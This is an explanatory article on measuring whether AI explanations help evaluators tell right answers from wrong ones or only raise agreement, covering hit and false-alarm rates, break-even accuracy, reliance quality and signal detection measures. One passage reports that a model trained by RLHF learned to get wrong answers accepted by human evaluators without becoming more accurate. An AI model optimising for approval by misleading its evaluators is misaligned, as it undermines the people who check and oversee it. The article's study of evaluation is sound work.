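# Measuring whether AI explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them agree more

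## Why more agreement need not mean better judgement

In many uses of AI systems, a person, called the evaluator, decides whether to accept or reject the system's answer. For example, a doctor confirms or overrules a suggested diagnosis, and a programmer accepts a proposed code change or sends it back. Many systems also give the evaluator an explanation, such as a written justification, a reasoning trace or its summary, or highlighting on the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. Designers usually add explanations in the hope that people who can see the reasons will notice when the reasons are bad.

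To test whether explanations help people judge AI answers, researchers have one group of evaluators judge the answers without explanations and another judge the same answers with them. The second group often agrees with the AI more, but this could happen for two reasons. The explanations may have improved discrimination, meaning that evaluators' acceptance of an answer depends more on whether it is right. Or they may have produced blanket acceptance, meaning that evaluators accept both right and wrong answers more readily and are no better at telling them apart.

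Suppose an evaluator judges 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with one of two kinds of explanation, A or B.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 6 | 54 | 62 |
| Explanation A | 60 | 4 | 64 | 76 |
| Explanation B | 56 | 8 | 64 | 68 |

Both kinds of explanation raise agreement from 54 answers to 64, so an experimenter who counted only agreement would rate them equal. With A, the evaluator accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. With B, acceptance rises by ten percentage points for both, from 60% to 70% of the right answers and from 30% to 40% of the wrong ones, so the evaluator accepts more answers without getting better at telling right from wrong. B still adds six correct judgements, because most of the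 answers are right and so most of the extra acceptances are correct.

### The four outcomes

Every judgement falls into one of four cells, according to whether the AI's answer is right and whether the evaluator accepts it. Three quantities fix the size of all four. AI accuracy, written p, is the share of the AI's answers that are right. H is the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. (The letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm", terms from the psychology of perception.)

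| | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | Correct judgement: pH | Mistake: (1 − p)F |
| Evaluator rejects | Mistake: p(1 − H) | Correct judgement: (1 − p)(1 − F) |

The top row adds up to the agreement rate, pH + (1 − p)F. Agreement is hard to interpret because an experimenter cannot recover H and F from this sum alone. The two correct cells, on the diagonal, add up to pooled accuracy, pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), the share of all judgements that are correct. For the evaluator without explanations, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 62%.

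Conditional accuracy scores right and wrong answers separately, as H for the right ones and 1 − F for the wrong ones. Without explanations, the evaluator in the example scores 60% and 70%; with explanation B, the scores are 70% and 60%. Reporting both numbers matters because pooled accuracy can be high even for someone who doesn't evaluate the answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a person who accepts every answer without reading anything reaches 90% pooled accuracy. That person's conditional accuracy is 100% on right answers and zero on wrong ones.

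Agreement can also stay fixed while the quality of judgement varies widely. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe a person who receives ten AI recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and always follows seven and overrules three, so the agreement rate is always 70%. If the person follows the seven right ones, every decision is correct. If they follow one wrong recommendation and overrule one right one, they make two mistakes and accuracy falls to 80%. Accuracy is 60% if they follow two wrong recommendations, and 40% if they follow all three.

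The same example shows that the common term "over-reliance" is ambiguous, a problem that H and F avoid. For Schoeffer and colleagues, a person over-relies when the share of advice they follow is larger than the share that is correct. Many other researchers count each acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance. The evaluator with explanation B accepts 64% of answers when 80% are right, and so under-relies in the first sense but over-relies eight times in the second.

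When a question has more than two possible answers, an evaluator can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question. Final accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong can therefore be lower than 1 − F, and many experiments report only this accuracy.

### What evaluators do and what they say

H and F describe a behaviour that researchers call reliance, which they distinguish from trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, states the standard distinction, in which trust is an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance is a behavioural choice. Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching which answers people take.

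People's trust in an AI is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting beliefs and intentions followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Higher scorers also used the explanations more and the underlying evidence less. One participant who checked the evidence explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude from earlier work that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what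 people do.

Higher confidence need not mean better judgement either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve abstract visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the answer appeared and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, so a researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that they helped.

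Most researchers want appropriate reliance, which means that people accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Observing behaviour is not enough to show this, since agreement is also behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how experimenters measure appropriate reliance. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured it objectively. They excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer.

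### The experiments that made the problem prominent

Much of the current concern goes back to experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; presented at CHI 2021). The paper started from a weakness in earlier studies. Many had found that people decide better when an AI explains itself, but in those studies the AI alone beat both people alone and people with AI help. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their scores, even if they accept its wrong answers along with its right ones.

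Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it assisted. They tested whether explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. In two of the three tasks, crowd workers read 50 reviews, of beers or of books on Amazon, and decided whether each was mainly positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, built on a language model called RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working without the AI scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

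In each task, one group worked without the AI, a baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. Some explanations gave reasons only for the recommended answer, while others also gave reasons for the runner-up. A third, "adaptive" kind added reasons for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low, to warn people to think harder. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words that a program called LIME chose by estimating their influence on the prediction, except that one further group saw passages one of the researchers had chosen by hand. People wrote all the explanations for the LSAT questions because no automatic method produced sensible ones.

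The researchers recruited 1,626 workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. They gave workers feedback after every review or question and paid a bonus for each correct answer. For the reviews, they paid a further bonus for accuracy above 90%, which workers could not earn just by copying the AI because it was right 84% of the time.

On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI scored 84%, while people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw reasons for the recommended answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and neither the adaptive explanations nor the hand-picked ones made people significantly more accurate than showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

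Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's recommended answer tended to raise people's accuracy on items the AI got right and, for beer reviews and LSAT questions, to lower it on items the AI got wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

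The exception was book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to discount the AI after seeing a few. The workers' own accounts fit this, since 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions. The idea is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and note that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

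Two features of the design limit the finding. The baseline already included a confidence score, so the experiments measured what explanations add to that score, not what they add to an answer shown alone. The AI also made few mistakes. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews, which left eight wrong answers, and it got seven of the 20 LSAT questions wrong. Many people contributed to each average, but the results about wrong answers depend on these few items per task, and a few unusual ones could change them.

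The workers' opinions of the AI's help also did not match their performance. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The paper is now best read as the study that posed the question. Its explanations were highlighted words and one- or two-sentence arguments, and its AI was a small model by present standards. A later reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, traced most of the lost performance on the LSAT questions to poor discrimination and very little to over-reliance. The pattern also does not always recur. Cohen and colleagues compared the expert explanations from the LSAT task with explanations by ChatGPT-5, in a study of 80 people with an AI that was right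 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and found the correct solution themselves on 27.5% of its wrong ones. With the ChatGPT-5 explanations, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. People agreed with more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, as with explanation A in the example above. The groups had only 20 people each, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, but the result is enough to show that explanations do not always work by making people accept whatever the AI says.

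This difference matters more when a developer uses evaluators' verdicts to train or check a model, because a model rewarded for getting its answers accepted can succeed by being right or by being convincing when it is wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the same danger when the judge is a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed it with human evaluators, who had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage. After one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward outputs that people approve, the model was hardly more accurate, but F, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, had risen from 41.0% to 65.1%.

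## How pooled accuracy hides harm on wrong answers

Researchers often judge explanations by whether they raise pooled accuracy, which combines evaluators' performance on the AI's right and wrong answers. If explanations lead evaluators to accept more of both, pooled accuracy rises or falls depending on how often the AI is right. When the AI is right most of the time, evaluators can accept many more of its mistakes and still have higher pooled accuracy.

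### The break-even point

Pooled accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). Suppose that explanations change H by ΔH and F by ΔF, while AI accuracy, p, stays the same. Subtracting the old pooled accuracy from the new one gives:

Change in pooled accuracy = pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF

The first term is what evaluators gain by accepting more right answers, and the second is what they lose by accepting more wrong ones. The two cancel out when AI accuracy equals:

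Break-even AI accuracy = ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF)

If H and F both rise, pooled accuracy rises when the AI's accuracy is above the break-even point and falls when it is below. The opposite holds if both fall, as when a warning makes evaluators more sceptical. Explanations that raise H and lower F, like explanation A in the earlier example, help at any AI accuracy, so they have no break-even point.

In an invented example, evaluators without explanations accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The acceptance rate for right answers (H) rises by 0.15 and the rate for wrong answers (F) by 0.30, so the break-even share of right answers is 0.30/0.45, or two thirds.

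| AI accuracy | Pooled accuracy without explanations | Pooled accuracy with explanations | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.0% | 62.5% | −7.5 |
| 60% | 72.0% | 69.0% | −3.0 |
| 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| 75% | 75.0% | 78.75% | +3.75 |
| 90% | 78.0% | 88.5% | +10.5 |

The evaluators behave in the same way in every row, and only the mix of right and wrong answers differs. Take 1,000 answers from the AI that is right 90% of the time. With explanations, evaluators accept 135 more of the 900 right answers and 30 more of the 100 wrong ones, which makes 105 more correct judgements. But they now let through 70 mistakes instead of 40. Anyone who relies on the accepted answers is also slightly worse off per answer, since 7.6% of them are wrong, up from 5.3%. (Whether these evaluators have become worse at telling right from wrong, or only readier to accept, is a separate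 question, which the signal detection measures d′ and c address.)

When the AI is usually right, pooled accuracy is a weak test of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. At 90% AI accuracy, accepting one percentage point more of the right answers (H) offsets accepting nine points more of the wrong ones (F). Someone who accepted 85% of the answers at random would score 78%. The evaluators in the example get the same score without explanations, even though they accept right answers twice as often as wrong ones. Even with explanations, they score below the 90% that someone would get by accepting everything.

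In the simplest kind of blanket acceptance, H and F rise by the same number of percentage points, so the break-even point is 50%. Explanations that only make people agree more, like explanation B in the earlier example, therefore raise pooled accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

Researchers partly control the AI's accuracy in an experiment, since they pick the questions and often decide how many wrong answers to include. Two teams could show the same explanations to the same kind of people and report opposite results because one team's AI was right 90% of the time and the other's was right half the time. A reader who knows H and F can only roughly estimate the result at another AI accuracy, because people may behave differently when the accuracy changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on highly reliable automation and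 too little on unreliable automation.

### The used-car experiment

The results of an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) can be split in this way. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each person looked at 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had settled the correct answers beforehand. The AI's advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected listings so that it was right on exactly 12 of each person's 16 (75%). Participants received a fixed payment and no feedback on their decisions.

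Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. The four groups of 60 people differed in whether they also saw an explanation of at most two sentences, and in whether they saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. People who were given both explanations and partial verdicts saw an explanation for each verdict. AI systems that combine several kinds of input usually show only the combined result, and the researchers expected people to examine the advice more critically if they saw the partial verdicts conflict.

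| What people saw | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice overridden (1 − F) | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Both additions raised pooled accuracy, and the two together raised it most. All four groups still scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every AI answer. The AI had been right in more than two thirds of the cases where people overrode it, so almost anything that discouraged overriding was likely to raise their scores.

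Pooled accuracy was 2.9 points higher in the two groups that saw explanations than in the two that did not, but the whole gain came from listings on which the AI was right. People who saw explanations accepted 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% for those who did not, but they overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%.

The rise in acceptance of right advice is statistically significant, but the fall in overriding wrong advice could easily be due to chance. For overriding, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the pool contained just 16 listings on which the AI was wrong. The pooled gain is marginal, since it passed a preregistered one-sided test but its two-sided confidence interval just reaches the value for no effect.

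Mishra and colleagues conclude that neither addition helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. For explanations, a safer conclusion is that the experiment detected no such help. With explanations, acceptance rose by 4.7 points on right advice and by 2.3 points on wrong advice. The difference between these increases is too small to establish, from this experiment, whether people became slightly better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or just more willing to accept any advice.

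### Reading the slope

The researchers also plot the four groups as points on a graph, with acceptance of right advice on the horizontal axis and overriding of wrong advice on the vertical axis. If an addition helps people tell right advice from wrong, they accept more of the right advice and override more of the wrong advice, so their point moves up and to the right. If it only makes them accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, the point moves down and to the right.

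The slope of the path between two points is the change in overriding for each extra point of right advice accepted. If acceptance of right and wrong advice rises by the same amount, the slope is −1. If pooled accuracy stays constant, the slope is −p/(1 − p), which is −3 when the AI is right 75% of the time. People can then lose up to three points of overriding for each point of acceptance they gain without lowering their score. In the invented example, F rises twice as much as H, so the slope is −2. This is a large loss in error-catching, but pooled accuracy still rises at this level of AI accuracy.

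People who saw everything accepted right advice more often than people who saw only the overall verdict (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). The change in overriding divided by the change in acceptance gives a slope of −0.88. Because uniform extra acceptance would give a slope of −1, Mishra and colleagues argue that the groups differ almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more often. Pooled accuracy still rose by five points because the slope is well above −3, the value at which pooled accuracy would not change.

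However, this path mixes two manipulations, because the last group saw both explanations and partial verdicts. The reported averages make it possible to calculate a slope for each:

| Addition | Change in right advice accepted | Change in wrong advice overridden | Slope | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +4.7 points | −2.3 points | −0.49 | 33% |
| Partial verdicts | +4.9 points | −6.1 points | −1.24 | 55% |

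The figure of −0.88 is therefore a blend, and quoting it as the effect of explanations would be a mistake. On these estimates, partial verdicts reduced overriding of wrong advice more than they increased acceptance of correct advice. With an AI that was right only half the time, they would slightly lower pooled accuracy, while explanations would still raise it. Both slopes depend on the uncertain estimates for wrong advice, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

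The harm from partial verdicts was concentrated in listings where the two verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. On these listings, seeing the partial verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Pooled accuracy rose by 3.8 points, even though people now missed three quarters of the AI's mistakes. On listings where the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing. The figures for wrong advice rest on only eight listings of each kind, so their size is uncertain, but the direction is the opposite of what the researchers had hoped for.

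### Quantity and quality of reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance, the share of the AI's recommendations that a person follows, from its quality, how well the person picks the ones to follow. Quantity is the agreement rate, and it limits how accurate a person can be.

Their example of ten recommendations, seven of them right, has so far covered only a person who follows seven. The same reasoning gives the limits for any other number:

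| Recommendations followed (of 10) | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if chosen at random | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 7 | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 9 | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If seven of an AI's ten recommendations are right, someone who follows nine must accept at least two wrong ones and can score at most 80%. Someone who follows only two must reject at least five right ones and can score at most 50%. If a is the share of recommendations followed and p is the share that are right, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − |a − p| and the lowest is |a − (1 − p)|. A perfect score is therefore possible only when people follow as many recommendations as are right. These formulas assume a yes-or-no question and an AI that is right more than half the time.

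The limits also show when a person can improve on the AI. Anyone who follows four or fewer of this AI's ten recommendations can't score above 70%, however well they choose which to follow, but a person who follows nine can still beat the AI by overriding one that is wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person must follow more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it.

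The random column describes a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Their expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a, which rises in a straight line as they follow more recommendations. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following it ten percentage points more often adds four points of accuracy without any skill. In small samples, an observer could also easily mistake luck for good judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows seven of the ten recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

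People can reach the same accuracy through very different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that gives ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong. People who follow half of them at random score 50% on average. One kind of explanation makes them follow only three recommendations, all of them right, and reject four right ones and all three wrong ones. Another kind makes them follow nine, including all three wrong ones, and reject only a right one. Pooled accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but people catch every mistake with the first kind of explanation and none with the second.

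Schoeffer and colleagues measure quality with a score called Q, which runs from 0 for the lowest accuracy possible given the share of recommendations a person follows to 1 for the highest. In the invented example with an AI that is right 90% of the time, Q falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when evaluators see explanations, even though pooled accuracy rises from 78% to 88.5%.

Q is not reliable in general, though. Schoeffer and colleagues write that Q does not depend on AI accuracy and so allows comparisons between studies with different AIs, but AI accuracy appears in its formula. If the AI in the invented example is right only half the time, the same changes in H and F move Q from 0.75 to 0.86. Q rises because, when people follow more recommendations than are right, it is the share of their rejections that are correct, and that share tends to be higher when more of the recommendations are wrong. A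 Q of 0.5 also does not mean guessing, since a person who follows seven of the ten recommendations at random has an expected Q of 0.3. The distinction between quantity and quality is sound, but H and F are a safer way to express it than Q.

Researchers often report the F1 score instead of accuracy when one kind of case is much more common than the other, but it also hides harm on wrong answers. The score combines H with the share of accepted answers that are right, and it gives no direct credit for rejecting wrong answers. (The name is unrelated to F.) Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 70% of the time has an F1 score of 82%. In the invented example, at 90% AI accuracy, explanations raise the F1 score from 87% to 94% even though people accept more wrong answers.

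### When the score does not move

Pooled accuracy can also stay flat while behaviour changes a lot if AI accuracy is near the break-even point. In the invented example, evaluators score 73.3% with and without explanations if the AI is right two thirds of the time. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that explanations had no effect, even though they raised the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted from 40% to 70%.

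The partial verdicts in the used-car experiment came close to this. They changed pooled accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. But when the researchers tested right and wrong advice separately, people accepted right advice significantly more often and overrode wrong advice significantly less often. These two effects partly cancel in the pooled score, so it was less able to reveal a change than either measure alone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, likewise found no detectable change in accuracy among 320 people, although people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones when they saw explanations.

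Readers can sometimes undo the pooling themselves. On yes-or-no questions, pooled accuracy and the agreement rate add up to 2pH + (1 − p), so a paper that reports both, along with AI accuracy, contains enough information to recover H and then F:

H = (pooled accuracy + agreement rate − (1 − p)) / 2p

F = (agreement rate − pH) / (1 − p)

Schoeffer and colleagues built a software tool that solves the equivalent equations and applied it to earlier experiments. In one, which compared static with interactive explanations, the AI was right about 67% of the time. People scored 61.5% with static explanations and 60.7% with interactive ones, a difference that looks negligible. They followed 85.9% and 87.9% of the recommendations, respectively. Solving for H and F shows that people with static explanations accepted about 85% of right recommendations and 87% of wrong ones. With interactive explanations,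 they accepted about 86% of right ones and just over 90% of wrong ones. Both groups therefore accepted wrong recommendations at least as readily as right ones, even though a score of about 61% might suggest some ability to catch the AI's mistakes.

A second experiment used explanations that highlighted either task-relevant features or gender-related ones, with an AI that was right 57.1% of the time. Pooled accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with task-relevant highlighting and 58.0% with gendered highlighting. Both kinds seem to have done slight harm, but the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations suggest different reasons. With task-relevant highlighting, people accepted 66% of right recommendations, compared with 67% without explanations, but they accepted 55% of wrong ones, up from 50%. With gendered highlighting, they accepted fewer of both, 63% of right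 recommendations and 48% of wrong ones. These differences are small, but they call for different remedies. People who saw task-relevant features needed help spotting the AI's mistakes, while those who saw gendered features had mainly become too reluctant to follow it when it was right.

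## Signal detection: sensitivity and readiness to accept

When H and F both rise, evaluators may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, worse at it, or only more ready to accept answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, can separate these possibilities. It applies to any yes-or-no judgement made on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present or whether a face appeared in an earlier set of photographs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how well people catch AI errors, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems.

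### From impressions to decisions

The evaluator forms some impression of how likely each AI answer is to be right. This impression may come from the evaluator's own knowledge, from checking the answer, or from the explanation, and it can range from doubtful to fairly confident.

Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but a right answer can look odd and a wrong one can look convincing, so the two sets of impressions overlap. The evaluator sets a threshold and accepts every answer whose impression exceeds it. Because of the overlap, no threshold separates all the right answers from all the wrong ones. Lowering the threshold makes the evaluator accept more of both.

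To put numbers on this, researchers usually assume that the impressions left by right answers and by wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that both curves have the same spread. They use that spread (one standard deviation) as the unit of measurement. If zero is the midpoint between the two averages and d′ is the distance between them, right answers average d′/2 and wrong answers average −d′/2. Call the threshold c. The shares of right and wrong answers above it are then:

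H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the scale: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations gives:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d′, and adding the two leaves −2c. An experimenter who knows H and F can therefore calculate both quantities:

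d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Sensitivity, d′, is zero when evaluators accept right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the two curves move apart. The criterion, c, is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the curves, so evaluators reject right answers as often as they accept wrong ones. A negative c means they lean toward accepting answers. Any spreadsheet can compute z, in Excel with the function NORM.S.INV. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for several kinds of task.

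### What d′ and c show in the invented examples

The first three rows below come from the evaluator who judged 100 answers, and the last two from the example in which explanations raised F from 40% to 70%.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers, no explanation | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 100 answers, explanation A | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| 100 answers, explanation B | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
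| Second example, without explanations | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Second example, with explanations | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | −1.08 |

Explanation A nearly doubles d′ and hardly moves the threshold. Explanation B leaves d′ unchanged and lowers the threshold, so it only makes people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. In the second example, d′ barely changes while c falls by 0.79, so almost all of the change is in readiness to accept, and by this measure the evaluators are no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

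The acceptance gap, H − F, leads to a different conclusion in the second example, where it falls from 40 percentage points to 25. H can't go above 100%, so once evaluators accept nearly all of the right answers, lowering the threshold further lets in mostly wrong ones, and the gap shrinks even if the two curves have not moved. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, argues that every measure based on a single pair of H and F, even one that looks theory-free, implies a theory of how people turn evidence into decisions. H − F fits people who either recognise whether an answer is right or guess, while d′ fits people whose impressions are graded and follow normal curves of equal spread. One pair of rates isn't enough to show which description is true.

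Wixted gives the example of a memory test on which half the faces are old and half are new. One person correctly labels 84% of both the old and the new faces. Another correctly labels 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The second person is just much readier to call a face old, with a c of about −1 instead of 0.

The reason people accept more answers cannot be inferred from a lower c, because H and F depend only on where the threshold sits relative to the two curves. If an explanation makes every answer, right or wrong, look better by the same amount and the evaluator's standard doesn't change, H and F rise exactly as they would if the evaluator had relaxed the standard. In the second example, a uniform boost of 0.79 standard deviations would produce the whole fall in c. The fall is therefore consistent with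 an evaluator who has stopped checking and with one who checks as carefully as before but finds fluent reasons persuasive. Asking people to take more care might help the first evaluator but do little for the second.

Comparing studies also requires checking which event each one counts as the signal. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests for job candidates who have to correct an AI's draft. They count each corrected error as a hit and each needlessly changed true statement as a false alarm. Treating errors rather than true statements as the signal leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c means candidates accept the AI's statements more readily.

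### Rates of 0% and 100%

If an evaluator accepts every right answer or rejects every wrong one, z is infinite and neither d′ nor c exists. This happens often when each person sees only a few wrong answers. Wixted's correction replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of answers of that kind, and a rate of 0% with 0.5/N. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of answers:

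Corrected rate = (number accepted + 0.5) / (N + 1)

Researchers apply the log-linear correction to everyone, including people whose rates are not extreme. In simulations, it consistently gave estimates of d′ somewhat below the true value, while the 0.5/N rule gave estimates that were further off and could be too high or too low.

When right answers outnumber wrong ones, both corrections can give a positive d′ to someone who accepts every answer. Each person in the used-car experiment saw 12 right answers and four wrong ones. For someone who accepted all 16, the log-linear correction would give an H of 12.5/13, or 96%, and an F of 4.5/5, or 90%. The resulting d′ is 0.49, although this person did not separate right from wrong. The 0.5/N rule gives 0.58. An explanation that leads more people to accept everything could raise the average d′ through the correction alone. Peh and colleagues recommend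 estimating sensitivity across several test items instead of from a single one. This reduces the problem because extreme rates become rarer as the counts grow.

### ROC curves and confidence ratings

An evaluator with a fixed d′ can produce many pairs of H and F, depending on the threshold. Plotting them with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Its equation follows from the definition of d′:

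H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

With a d′ of 1.1, an evaluator who accepts 10% of wrong answers accepts 43% of right ones. One who accepts 40% of wrong answers accepts 80% of right ones, and one who accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts 95% of right ones. These last two points nearly match the evaluators in the second example without and with explanations, who moved along a single curve. Explanations that improve discrimination would move people to a higher curve, closer to the top left corner, which represents accepting every right answer and no wrong ones. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, H equals F and acceptance carries no information about correctness.

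An experiment that records only "accept" or "reject" yields one point per condition, and the rest of the curve is an assumption. Graded confidence ratings trace more of it. Suppose evaluators rate each answer as certainly wrong, probably wrong, probably right or certainly right. The experimenter first counts only "certainly right" as acceptance, then adds "probably right", then "probably wrong", and works out H and F each time. An evaluator with a d′ of 1.1 might produce these figures:

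| Ratings counted as acceptance | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly right" only | 33% | 6% |
| "Certainly right" or "probably right" | 71% | 29% |
| Everything except "certainly wrong" | 94% | 67% |

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when ratings are unrelated to correctness and 1 when they separate right from wrong answers perfectly. In the model with two normal curves, AUC is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.78 for a d′ of 1.1. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives 0.76, which is slightly too low because the lines run below the curve. Wixted notes that AUC is often more robust than d′ for applied work because it does not depend on normal curves of equal spread.

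### Calibration is a different virtue

Confidence ratings also let researchers measure calibration, which is how well an evaluator's stated confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. An evaluator is calibrated if, among the answers they rate as 70% likely to be right, about 70% are right. A person can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused.

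If an AI is right 80% of the time, an evaluator who rates every answer as 80% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because the ratings are the same for right and wrong answers. A second evaluator who gives 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one has a perfect AUC of 1 but is miscalibrated, because none of the answers rated 85% likely to be right are right.

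The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts ratings into bins, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of ratings in its bin. The first evaluator's error is zero, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21.

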